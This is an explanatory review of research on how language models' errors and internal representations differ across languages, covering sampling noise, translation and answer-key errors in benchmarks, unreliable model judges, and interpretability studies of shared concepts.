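Faulty procedure is easiest to study in mathematics, where the model has to work out the answer. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, sorted by hand all the errors that a large Qwen model made in 11 languages. On competition problems, most of the errors were in logic or calculation, and in French, Russian and Thai all of them were. On INCLUDE, the predecessor of INCLUDE-2.0, most were factual, including more than 96% of those in Bengali and Chinese. The model rarely misread the question, unlike the much smaller Qwen3-4B, which failed most Swahili word problems because it misread them.

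Skorobogat and colleagues also found that models almost always reasoned in English, whatever the language of the question. That is a simple reason for a faulty method to recur, since a model that has understood a Thai problem works on it much as it would on the English version. But the researchers counted the kinds of error in each language and did not check whether the same problem produced the same wrong number in all of them. Reasoning in English can also add errors that depend on the language. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) describes a model that took "he sent two letters to each of them" to mean two letters in total when it reasoned in English, but not when it reasoned in the language of the question.

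Changing the numbers in a problem tests whether a model has a reliable method. Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026) made five new versions of each of 248 school mathematics problems in nine languages for *MGSM-Pro*. When only the numbers changed, accuracy fell in every language for all ten models in their main results. GPT-4.1 dropped from 96.4% to 81.5% in English and from 79.0% to 58.5% in Igbo. The stronger Gemini 3.0 Pro dropped only from 90.2% to 86.2%, averaged over the nine languages.

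One possible reason is that the models had partly memorised the original problems, which have been public for years, and could use what they remembered in other languages too. The new numbers may also have made the arithmetic harder. In either case, the weakness recurs in every language, but low-resource languages generally lost more, so a shared weakness can still widen the gap between languages.

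A model that reaches the same wrong number in two languages may have made different mistakes. Sun and colleagues compared, step by step, the reasoning models wrote in different languages. The steps were less alike when both answers were wrong than when both were right. Most of that difference disappeared when they compared questions of similar difficulty, so it mainly reflects how hard the questions were. Still, a reviewer who checked only the quarter of agreeing answers with the least similar steps would find 44% of the shared errors, compared with 25% for a random quarter.

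Written reasoning may not show how a model arrived at its answer, so some researchers look at its internal activity instead. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* examined five models on mathematics problems with valid reasoning in six languages. The study identified internal features that looked alike across languages, then swapped their values between languages to see whether the output changed. Features that looked more alike were not consistently more interchangeable, and the amount of sharing varied greatly between models. If a model can reach the same right answer through partly different internal processes in different languages, it can presumably reach the same wrong answer that way too.

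## How much of the difference between languages is noise or bad measurement?

A language model usually picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has calculated, so it can give different answers to the same question. Many comparisons between languages use only one answer per language. If a model gives the correct year in Hindi and a different one in Hebrew, it may lack the fact in Hebrew, or the Hebrew answer may have been an unlucky draw. Someone may also have mistranslated the question or scored the answer wrongly.

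### Biased and unbiased errors

In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how much of the difference between languages comes from chance in sampling the model's answers. In their terms, a fact's source language is the language in which the training data states it, and a target language is any other language in which someone asks about it. One of their example questions, "When was Kreeda Bharti established?", is based on an article that exists only in the Hindi Wikipedia. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gives the correct answer, 1992, in Hindi but often gets it wrong in Hebrew.

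If the model doesn't recognise the name Kreeda Bharti in Hebrew, it has to guess, and its guesses need not centre on 1992. Piratla and colleagues call this a biased error. If the model has the date but is less confident of it in Hebrew, its answers should scatter around 1992, which they call an unbiased error. In a sample of a hundred answers, the years varied widely in the languages other than Hindi, but their average was close to 1992.

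To make this precise, Piratla and colleagues assume that the model gives every possible answer a score. A standard function, softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. Multiplying all the scores by a larger number concentrates the probability on the top answer, and multiplying them by a smaller number spreads it out. The probabilities of the answers are then

source language: softmax(α₁ z)

target language, unbiased error: softmax(α₂ z)

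target language, biased error: softmax(α₂ z′)

Here z is the pattern of scores in the source language, z′ is a pattern with a different top answer, and α₁ and α₂ set how concentrated the answers are. For a given model, each question is of one type or the other. The unknown quantity is π, the share of questions on which the error is unbiased.

Asking repeatedly and taking the most common answer makes the languages agree more often if the error is unbiased, but less often if it is biased. Suppose the model always says 1992 in Hindi, while in Hebrew it says 1992 in 40% of answers and three other years in 20% each. A single Hebrew answer matches the Hindi one 40% of the time, but the most common of a hundred answers matches about 99% of the time. If the model instead says 1986 in 40% of Hebrew answers, and 1992 and two other years in 20% each, a single answer matches 20% of the time and the most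 common of a hundred almost never does.

Piratla and colleagues ran this test on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-R1, all of which are now out of date. They used two sets of questions and collected ten answers to each question in each language.

Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) wrote the first set, *ECLeKTic*. Its 384 questions come from articles that existed in only one of 12 Wikipedias, such as the German article on the actor who dubs Brad Pitt. They had the questions translated into the other 11 languages, and people checked the translations. A missing article makes it more likely that the training text in that language lacks the fact, but doesn't prove it. The second set is a version of MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, with the answer options in a mixture of languages. It covers five European languages.

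The difference between source and target shrank on both sets as Piratla and colleagues averaged over more answers. They estimate that errors are unbiased for about 90% of ECLeKTic questions and about 95% of MMLU questions.

Their model also predicts that a fact the language model recalls with very high confidence in the source language should also be recalled in the target language. With 20 possible answers and target scores half as large as the source scores, a source confidence of 95% guarantees a target confidence of at least 50%, and 99% guarantees about 70%. Agreement between languages did rise with source confidence, and the gap nearly vanished at the highest confidence levels. This could also be because the facts recalled with the most confidence tend to be the best documented, and may have appeared in the training data in several languages.

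### What the 90% estimate measures

Both percentages are shares of all the questions, including those a model answers correctly in every language. On ECLeKTic, the five models were between 4 and 13 points less accurate in the target languages than in the source language. If errors were biased on 10% of the questions, those questions could produce most of a gap that size. So the estimate of 90% doesn't mean that noise causes 90% of the gap.

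The method for ECLeKTic also makes bias hard to see. A separate program turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each question, Piratla and colleagues computed one average embedding for the source answers and another for the answers from all 11 target languages together. They counted a question as unbiased if the two averages were about as close as correct answers in different languages usually are. If only the Hebrew answers centred on the wrong value, averaging them with the other ten languages would dilute the error. Different sets of answers can also have the same average. For example, a model that gives 1982 half the time and 2002 the other half averages 1992 without ever giving that year.

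Nor is it surprising that the distance shrank as they averaged more answers. The expected squared distance between two averages is roughly

d² + V/n

where d is the distance between the true centres, V depends on how scattered the answers are, and n is the number of answers averaged. The second term shrinks even when d is large, so only the level at which the distance settles can reveal bias.

The MMLU figure comes from comparing the answers directly, but some disagreements count only in part. For example, if one option gets 60% of the answers in the source version but 40% in the mixed version, where another option overtakes it, the question counts as only 0.2 of a mismatch. The share of questions with the same top answer must therefore be lower than 95%.

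The best evidence comes from the ECLeKTic questions that ask for a year, because they can be graded without embeddings or a judge. With ten answers per question, the difference in accuracy between source and target languages was no longer statistically significant for three of four models. These questions make up only about 18% of the set, probably fewer than a hundred distinct questions, so the test could have missed a modest gap. Noise seems to be a large part of the difference for strong models in well-documented languages, but this evidence isn't enough to conclude that it is nearly all of it.

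The noise also affects ECLeKTic's measure of how well knowledge passes between languages. Goldman and colleagues take the questions a model answers correctly in the source language and calculate the share it also gets right in a target language. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 65%. But a model that answers each question correctly 80% of the time in every language would score 80%, even though it knows the facts equally well in all of them. Asking the questions again in the source language would provide a baseline, but the published table sets the source language at 100% by definition.

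### Why temperature zero doesn't settle it

Removing the randomness instead of averaging over it can make a noisy error look like bias. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of tokens is, and at zero the model always takes the most probable one. At temperature zero, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave 1986 every time for Kreeda Bharti, which on its own would have looked like bias. At the default temperature, its answers averaged 1991.7, with a spread of 8.4 years. When asked what year Lake Fucino was declared drained, which was 1878, the model answered 1870 at temperature zero and averaged 1875 at temperature 1.

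Taking the most probable token at each step doesn't necessarily lead to the most probable answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash reasons in writing before it answers. Many individually improbable lines of reasoning may together make 1992 the most probable answer, even if the single most probable line ends in 1986. Piratla and colleagues suspect that always taking the top token leads the model into text unlike its training data.

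### Why confidence drops, and where

Calling an error unbiased doesn't explain why the model is less sure in Hebrew. Names seem to be part of the reason. When Piratla and colleagues put the names from the source-language question into the translated ones, 60–70% of the gap disappeared for Gemini 2.0 models. But unfamiliar spellings don't seem to fully explain the problem. The name Pavagadh, a Hindu pilgrimage site, appears on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean, yet a question about it got the right answer in almost every language. Piratla and colleagues suggest that contradictory statements in the training text might make a model hedge, but they leave the cause open. A failure in the late layers, which turn an encoded answer into words, could also make the answers vary more.

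Low confidence can also reflect only grammar. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 12B gives "Paris" a probability of 90% after "The capital of France is", but only 13% after the German equivalent. This is probably because the model spreads the probability over other ways of continuing the German sentence, not because it is less certain of the capital.

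The result may not extend to rarer languages. Piratla and colleagues checked low-resource languages separately, but they chose Hebrew and Indonesian, which have far more text than Amharic or Igbo. They also tried adding five translations of each question to the prompt, which should make the answers more consistent if the errors are unbiased. Across all of ECLeKTic, this raised the share of questions answered correctly in both source and target for all five models, including from 23.7% to 35.7% for DeepSeek-R1. But when both languages were low-resource, it lowered the score for all four Gemini and GPT models, and GPT-5 fell from 46.6% to 31.0%. That group contains few questions, so the drop may be due to chance, but it doesn't support the claim that the pattern holds for every combination of languages. Models also misread questions more often in languages they handle poorly, and a misread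 question should produce a biased error.

There is less evidence on weaker models. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) collected 20 answers per question from each of four open models, with varied wording, and still found unstable answers across languages. However, its measure compares the whole spread of answers, so it rises both when answers are more scattered and when they centre on a different answer.

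### Errors that repetition doesn't remove

Errors in another language are unbiased if the answers scatter around the model's source-language answer, even if that answer is wrong. Suppose a model always gives the wrong year, 1913, for the Lindholm Bridge in English, and its Hindi answers scatter around 1913. If researchers collect one answer per language, the model seems to make two unrelated mistakes. If they collect many, 1913 is the most common answer in both languages, which shows that the error is a language-invariant failure. Researchers can therefore find more of these failures by asking each question repeatedly.

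In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) called a model's error self-consistent if its answer at temperature zero and 15 more answers at temperature 0.5 all had the same meaning. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied from one answer to the next, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

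Checks that use agreement as a sign of truth fail on these mistakes. One such check scores answers by how much repeated samples differ in meaning. For Llama 3.1 8B on the science questions, it scored errors that varied between samples as worse than correct answers 88% of the time. It did so for self-consistent errors only 46% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

Self-consistent errors are natural candidates for language-invariant failures, but Tan and colleagues compared models rather than languages. A model could repeat one wrong year in English and a different one in Hindi. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error, the larger Llama 3.1 70B made the same error on only 9.6%. That is far below the 60% match between models on multiple-choice tests, partly because the 9.6% is a share of all the questions Qwen got wrong this way, including ones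 Llama got right. Still, it suggests that many of these errors come from the particular model rather than from the question. Tan and colleagues don't settle the cause, but they mention widespread misconceptions in the training text as one possibility. A temperature of 0.5 also narrows the range of answers, so some of these errors would probably vary at a higher temperature, as the answer of 1986 for Kreeda Bharti did.

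### Mistranslated questions and misread answers

Repeating a question many times doesn't help if the question is wrong. The clearest example is in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, which re-examined MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages. GPT-5 originally scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French, a surprising gap for a language with so much available text. The table shows how scores changed when the researchers improved how the scoring program read numbers, corrected the questions, or did both.

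| Model and language | Original | Better number reading | Corrected questions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, English | 97.6 | 97.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| GPT-5, French | 80.0 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 98.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B, English | 98.4 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2 | 86.4 | 44.0 | 91.2 |
| GPT OSS 20B, English | 97.6 | 98.0 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| GPT OSS 20B, Swahili | 75.6 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 81.2 |

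The original program read the French "2.000" (two thousand) as 2, and it failed on the Bengali digits that Gemma often used. In the German questions, an orange that cost "5 less" than a watermelon had become five times cheaper, and a question about girls who were not in the scouts had become one about girls who were. After corrections to both the program and the questions, GPT-5's gap between English and French was 1.2 points, or three questions.

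The corrections slightly favour the models, because the researchers rewrote questions that strong models had failed until the models could solve them. This bias can't fully explain the results, since GPT OSS 20B still had an 18-point gap between English and Swahili after the corrections. For the strongest models, nearly all of the difference between languages on this test came from bad measurement, but some weaker models really do perform worse in some languages.

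The effect of translation varies on other tests. In *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) examined machine translations of five common tests into 20 European languages. Accuracy was about 6 to 8 points lower on questions with a translation error, after controlling for whether the model could solve the English question and for flaws in the English. In a French ethics question, for example, "Wrong" had become "Faux", which means factually false. Piratla and colleagues encountered the same problem, which may explain some of their remaining biased cases on MMLU.

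The damage is greater when the model has to carry out a long task. *GAIA-v2-LILT* (2026) tested three models as agents on machine-translated tasks in five languages. Scores rose by 11 to 33 points after linguists corrected the tasks, but the gap between Arabic and English was still up to 30 points. *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar* (2026) found only small effects of translation in a few hundred Chinese questions, and the effects depended on how the program extracted the answers.

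Translation can also affect which wrong answer a model picks. According to *Recovered in Translation* (2026), the translators of GlobalMMLU handled questions and answers separately, so the grammar of an option doesn't always fit the question in languages such as Ukrainian. If a wrong option fits better than the right one, a model may choose it only in Ukrainian. Mishra and colleagues used GlobalMMLU to compare each model's answers across languages, so some of the disagreement they measured may come from the translations.

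### Wrong answer keys

Translators copy the answer key along with the questions, so a wrong key can make a right answer look like a language-invariant failure. For example, in one MGSM problem, Adrien's salary is $40,000, which is 30% higher than Lylah's, and the task is to find their total pay after both salaries rise by 40%. The correct total is about $99,077, but the key had $95,200, which would be right if Lylah earned 30% less than Adrien.

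Errors in answer keys also spread from one test to the next, because developers rarely revisit a key after release and often build new tests from old ones (Land, 2026, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*).

Recent audits suggest that bad measurement is a serious problem on hard questions. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists check six English-language tests. On the three drawn from public sources, the physicists examined 152 cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed every attempt. The model was at fault in only four of them; in the other 148, the question, the answer key or the scoring was wrong. One scoring program had rejected P/(3√6) because the key gave the equivalent √6P/18. Correcting errors and removing flawed questions raised the model's score on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test written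 by experts, from 47.3% to 78.7%.

These cases were selected because the model had failed, so they don't show how common bad keys are overall. But a search for language-invariant failures turns up failures of this kind. Bad keys also make up a larger share of the remaining errors as models improve. If 2% of the keys are wrong, they account for about a tenth of a model's apparent errors when it scores 80%, and about half when it scores 96%.

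When many models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key may be wrong, but their agreement is not enough to overturn it. *From Small to Large*, a November 2026 paper on medical questions, used Claude Opus 5.5 to audit the keys and gave every flagged fault a second review. There were 94 questions that all 12 models had missed and on which at least eight gave the same answer. The audit found fault with 59 of them. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) found much less reason to doubt the key in cybersecurity tests. It flagged questions on which at least half the models chose the same answer against the key. Among those it checked, the key was wrong in 24% and correct in 65%.

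### Unreliable judges

For open questions, researchers often use a second language model as a judge, which may be less accurate in some languages. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time in both English and Telugu, and the judge wrongly rejects 2% of its correct English answers and 15% of its correct Telugu ones. The measured scores are then 78% and 68%, a gap of ten points that comes entirely from the judge. In safety tests, a judge may also count an incomprehensible reply as safe.

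In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) asked five models to judge correct reference answers in up to 25 languages, so a perfect judge would have accepted every one. They measured agreement across languages with Fleiss' kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The average was about 0.3, and low-resource languages did worst.

That figure makes the judges look worse than they were. When a judge accepts nearly everything, chance agreement is very high, so a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. On one set of reading questions, the model Aya Expanse accepted 97% of the answers and had a kappa of 0.30, which implies that its verdicts in two languages matched about 96% of the time. The results for GPT-4o on mathematics are more worrying. It rejected 15% of the correct answers, and its verdicts in two languages matched only about 80% of the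 time. Newer judges are probably better than these older ones, but researchers often don't check. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) lists studies that never compared their judge with human ratings, or reported a single figure for all languages.

### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison needs enough repeated answers in every language, sampled at the temperature people normally use. If a model gives 1931 in 40% of its Hindi answers and 1913 in 30%, 1913 will still be the more common answer in more than a quarter of samples of ten. The comparison also needs a second set of answers in the source language, because even two sets in the same language will differ somewhat.

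Changing the language also changes the wording, so researchers have to measure the effect of wording alone. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained English and Spanish models from scratch on the same text, translated for the Spanish models. On a multiple-choice science test, the smallest English model scored 5.3 points higher than its Spanish counterpart. When the two models had to write out their answers, they scored 33.1% and 33.2%. The researchers also trained a model on English text translated into Spanish and back, and found that differences in wording could create a gap even within English. Scoring each option by the best of several phrasings shrank these gaps.

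Paraphrasing a question can show whether a model's mistake depends on the wording. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reworded English questions that two small models had answered wrongly. About 62% of the errors disappeared under at least one rewording or similar change, and the classification of errors was fairly stable with about ten paraphrases. If English paraphrases change a model's answer as often as a switch to Hindi does, sensitivity to wording could explain the difference without any effect specific to Hindi. The method works best with open questions, because a model that guesses at random each time on a four-option question has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts.

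Finally, people who know both languages should check the questions, the accepted answers and a sample of the judge's verdicts in each language. They should look most closely at mistakes that persist when the test is repeated. Piratla and colleagues translated some of their remaining biased questions back into English and found that the Chinese version of one had turned a festival called Rock Basement into "Rock Cellar". When they restored the original name, the error went away.

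## Do models hold one set of concepts for all languages?

Some mistakes stay the same in every language even after researchers repeat the questions and correct the test. A representation shared across languages could explain them, but so could the same error stored separately for each language. The answers alone can't show which explanation is right, so researchers examine the numbers inside the model.

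### How researchers look inside a model

The simplest way to test for shared concepts is to compare the vectors that a model produces for a sentence and its translation. A vector is a list of numbers, and the residual stream contains one for every token at each layer. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. Vectors in the same layer may be similar whatever the text, so researchers subtract the average similarity of unrelated sentences. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for 5,260 English sentences and their Chinese translations. In the four models tested, the vectors for a sentence and its translation were more similar than those for unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers.

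The logit lens, which reads a middle layer as if it were the last, applies the model's final step early. It multiplies a vector h from an earlier layer by U, a table with one row of numbers for each token the model can produce, and turns the scores into probabilities with softmax:

p = softmax(U h)

The lens misses any part of h that is unrelated to the next token. It is also less reliable in early layers, where the vectors can have a very different form from those in the last layer.

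A sparse autoencoder splits a vector into readable parts. Single neurons, the individual units of the network, are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild h as a sum of a few directions from a very long list:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each direction d is a feature, the number a in front of it is the feature's strength, and b is a constant. For any token, nearly all the strengths are zero. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most. These might all contain words for size, or all be in French. The rebuilt vector never exactly equals h, so the features can miss something important.

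All three methods show only correlations. An English and a Hindi question may produce similar vectors that have no influence on the answers. Activation patching tests for causes. Researchers run a model on two prompts, copy a vector from the first run into the same layer of the second, and let the second run continue. If the answer changes, the later layers must have used something in the copied vector. Researchers can also get causal evidence by adding a vector to the existing one, which is called steering, or by turning individual features up and down.

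### English words in the middle layers

The logit lens started a debate about whether models "think in English". *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky et al., 2024) applied it to Llama 2, an open model whose training text was 89.7% English and only 0.13% Chinese. One prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then asked for the Chinese translation of "fleur" ("flower"). Nothing in the prompt was in English, yet in the middle layers the most probable next word was "flower". The table shows the general pattern for translation into Chinese in the largest Llama 2 model, which has 80 layers.

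| Layers | What the logit lens shows |
|---|---|
| 1–40 | No word stands out |
| 41–70 | The English word is the most probable |
| 71–80 | The Chinese word is the most probable |

Wendler and colleagues interpret the middle layers as a concept space that lies closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model was trained on so much English. The late layers then turn the concept into a word of the output language. Although the model appears to translate into English and then into Chinese, they drew this more cautious conclusion because the middle-layer vectors contained much more than an English word. They measured how closely each vector lined up with the directions that determine the next token. Until about layer 70, this alignment was only around 20% of the value for a typical token's own vector, and it then rose to about 30%. Most of the vector was therefore free to hold other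 information, such as the context and the language to answer in.

If this is right, the language that appears in the middle layers should depend on the training text, and Wu and colleagues found that it does. When Llama 3 processed Chinese Wikipedia text, the English translation of the next word was more probable than the Chinese word from about layer 17 until near the last layer. In Baichuan 2, a model trained mostly on Chinese, the middle layers leaned towards Chinese even when the input was English. BLOOM, whose training text was more balanced, showed no clear language there, and the lens mostly produced meaningless symbols. BLOOM's vectors for translated sentences were still similar, so a model can apparently share content between languages in a form that resembles none of them.

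### Changing the concept without changing the language

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching to test whether a model handles concept and language separately. They gave Llama 2 7B pairs of translation prompts. In one pair, the first prompt was to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the second was to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the vector at the end of the "book" prompt into the "lemon" run, one layer at a time across the model's 32 layers.

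| Layer of the copied vector | Most probable answer in the "lemon" run |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese, as before |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

In layers 12 to 16, the copied vector changed the output language but not the concept. By then it contained the instruction to answer in Italian but not yet the concept "book". This shows that the output language and the concept arrive at different layers, but the concept could still depend on the input language. The model might represent the German and Spanish words for "book" differently and use a separate translation procedure for each pair of languages.

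Dumas and colleagues tested this by averaging the vectors for the same concept from five prompts with different input and output languages. If each vector is the sum of a common concept and a language-specific part, averaging preserves the concept. If the five vectors are unrelated, the average contains each at only a fifth of its strength, and the model should be less able to use it. When they replaced the vectors for "lemon" with the average for "book", the model was more likely to give the right Chinese word for "book" than when they used a vector from a single prompt. They found the same improvement in five other models.

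One of the five input languages was Chinese, which may have made the Chinese answer easier. But the averages also worked when the model had to write an English definition of the concept and no source prompt contained English. The larger limitation is that the concepts were simple, mostly things someone could draw. Dumas and colleagues did not test words such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods, which has no one-word equivalent in English.

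Wu and colleagues tested a broader quality, whether a text is positive or negative. They subtracted Llama 3's vector for "Bad" from its vector for "Good" and added the difference while the model continued Spanish and Chinese reviews and posts. The difference between the English words' vectors shifted the tone about as well as the difference between their Spanish or Chinese equivalents, with little loss of fluency. The model must represent tone similarly enough in the three languages for the English vectors to work in the other two, though many different concepts could share such a broad quality.

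### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces a whole computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that is now out of date. The researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Using a tool related to the sparse autoencoder, they graphed the features that contributed to each answer and how those features influenced one another.

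In English, French and Chinese, the word for "small" activated features connected with size, and the request for an opposite activated features for opposites. Together, these features activated others for largeness. Separate features tracked the language of the prompt, partly from its opening quotation mark, and helped select the word for "large" in that language.

The researchers identified 27 features in the parts of the graph that the languages shared. Of these, 20 (74%) were active in all three prompts, but only 10 (37%) remained in all three graphs after the researchers removed features with little influence on the answer. Counting active features therefore makes the three computations look more alike than counting influential ones does.

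The researchers then changed one part of the computation at a time. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt. When they replaced the size features with features for heat, the model gave the opposite of "hot". When they replaced the early language features, the model answered the original question in a different language. The results are strong, but the synonym features had to be several times more active than normal to change the answer, which suggests that they capture only part of the mechanism.

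To see whether the pattern was general, Anthropic's researchers compared paragraphs on many subjects with their French and Chinese translations. For each pair of versions, they measured overlap by dividing the number of features active in both by the number active in either. Overlap was highest in the middle layers and low in the first and last layers. It was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the two European languages. If overlap generally increases with model size, current models may share more features between languages than most of the small models researchers have examined, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

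Other studies also suggest that models share representations across languages. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports that models trained from scratch on different mixtures of languages used nearly identical representations across languages, and separated the languages in later layers, where the models produced words. *The Same but Different* found evidence that models use the same internal circuit for English and Chinese when the two languages share a grammatical process.

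### When a model settles the language and the content

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) used translation failures to investigate the order of these steps. They looked for sentences that a model translated well in one direction but badly in another, such as from Hindi into English but not from Kashmiri into English. They then copied the vector at the end of the successful prompt into the failing run, one layer at a time.

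If the output improves, the copied vector may have supplied the meaning of that sentence or only a general signal, such as "write in English". A general signal should work whichever sentence it comes from, so Qian and Scherrer tested for one by also copying vectors from successful translations of unrelated sentences, and an average of the vectors from many successful translations.

In Gemma 3 4B, a signal to write in English took effect at layers 15 and 16, regardless of the source sentence. From layer 17 on, content mattered, and a vector from the same sentence improved the translation while one from an unrelated sentence made it worse. Vectors from runs with other target languages mostly took effect only around layers 22 to 24, so Qian and Scherrer concluded that the model starts from an English default and settles the final language later. They found the same order in two other models,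 although the change in Llama was gradual.

| Layer at which each kind of information takes effect | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English default | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Choice between closely related target languages | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| Total number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |

The late choice of language seems to conflict with the earlier experiment, in which a copied vector could switch Llama 2 to Italian at layer 12, but the two experiments measured different things. Dumas and colleagues looked at the first token of a single word, while Qian and Scherrer looked at whole sentences, where a model may return to the language named in the prompt after a few words. Whether the language or the concept comes first can also depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues mention a parallel study of factual recall in which the concept came first.

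Qian and Scherrer also used multiple-choice reading questions that Gemma answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. When they copied a vector from the successful run into the failed one, the model got 22% of the failed questions right if they copied it at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Vectors from other questions never raised accuracy much above the 25% expected from guessing. The later layers could give the right answer once they had the right content, so most of these failures must have arisen earlier. But the answers were the letters A to D in every language, so the copied vector may have contained only the model's choice of letter and not the meaning of the passage.

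The study also reveals a weakness of sparse autoencoders. In Gemma, copying whole vectors at the critical layer switched 76–97% of outputs to English. When the researchers instead changed the features they had linked to each language, the share of outputs in English stayed at or below 5%. Features described the difference between Swedish and Norwegian Nynorsk, two closely related languages, well, but changing them at the end of the prompt had almost no effect on the output language. Sparse autoencoders may therefore miss signals that influence the output, and the features they do find may have little influence at the point where researchers find them.

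### What languages keep separate

Models need some language-specific features to write in a particular language. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) searched about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B and found 540 that each belong to just one of the 15 languages tested. These were mostly in the middle to late layers, while features common to nine or more languages were mostly in the early to middle layers. Suppressing one language's features made the model worse at predicting text in that language and had relatively little effect on other languages. Activating them could shift the output towards that language.

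These features show that models have separate machinery for separate languages, but they are weaker evidence about whether facts and concepts are separate. To qualify, a feature had to be active on more than 10% of the tokens in a language and in at least 98% of its texts. A feature that represented a bridge's opening date only in Swahili would be active far too rarely to qualify. Two of the English features responded to things like conjunctions, dates, filler words and punctuation, which have more to do with how people write English than with any particular concept.

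*Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) is more direct counter-evidence because it concerns content. It reports that, in three models, the neurons that encode social bias largely differ across four languages. English and Chinese overlapped most, at 31% in Llama, 21% in Gemma and 17% in Olmo. Overlap was low for pairs that included Filipino, the language with the least text, and fell to 7% for Chinese and Filipino in Olmo.

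Even these figures could be well above chance. If each language's bias neurons made up 1% of the network, two unrelated sets would share only about 1% of their neurons. A concept can also be spread over many neurons, so two languages could use a similar direction in the residual stream even if their strongest neurons differ. Still, the result suggests that sharing is weaker for low-resource languages, and that a model may hold partly separate versions of the same prejudice.

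Similar features aren't always interchangeable. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* trained an autoencoder to produce similar features for the same mathematics problem in different languages, then tested swapping them. The training raised similarity at nearly every layer, but its benefit for swapping grew with depth in Qwen, was absent in Gemma, and varied by layer in Llama and Phi. Rewarding similarity will produce more of it, so researchers need to test separately whether the model uses the features in the same way.

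A concept may also differ between models that learned different languages. For *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) trained 40 small models, some on English alone and others on English plus one of eight other languages. They measured where each model placed 1,000 English concepts along 50 contrasts, such as red and white. One model might place "wedding dress" nearer to white than another does.

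Two separately trained models can encode the same thing in different coordinates, so Mukherjee and colleagues first rotated one model's vectors to match the other's on 3,000 common words. They then compared the 1,000 concepts, which were not among those words. In all 32 comparisons, the bilingual and English-only models differed from each other more than English-only models that had started from different random numbers did. On average, the differences were largest in the middle layers, where other researchers found the most sharing.

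The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the second language. In half of the comparisons, both models trained on the same amount of English, so the bilingual one trained for twice as long, and the extra training could explain the differences. In the rest, both trained for the same time, so the differences could arise because the bilingual one trained on half as much English. It is harder to explain in either way why some concepts moved in opposite directions depending on the second language, but each bilingual condition had only one training run, so some of those reversals may be chance. Mukherjee and colleagues also did not test whether the models' answers changed.

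### Do models think in English?

*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) argues that models largely think in English. It reports that they determine the meaning of their output in a form closest to English, and that steering works better with vectors from English text, even when the model is writing in another language. The effect was weakest in Aya 23, the most multilingual model compared, and strongest in Gemma 2, the least multilingual.

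*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from mathematics problems in 11 languages. The researchers cut off the models' written reasoning at various points and checked whether the correct answer was already available. It often was, especially in high-resource languages, and in every language the models' internal predictions developed much as they did in English. The researchers interpret this similarity as a sign of an English-centred process, but it would also appear if all the languages, including English, used a common process that belonged to none of them.

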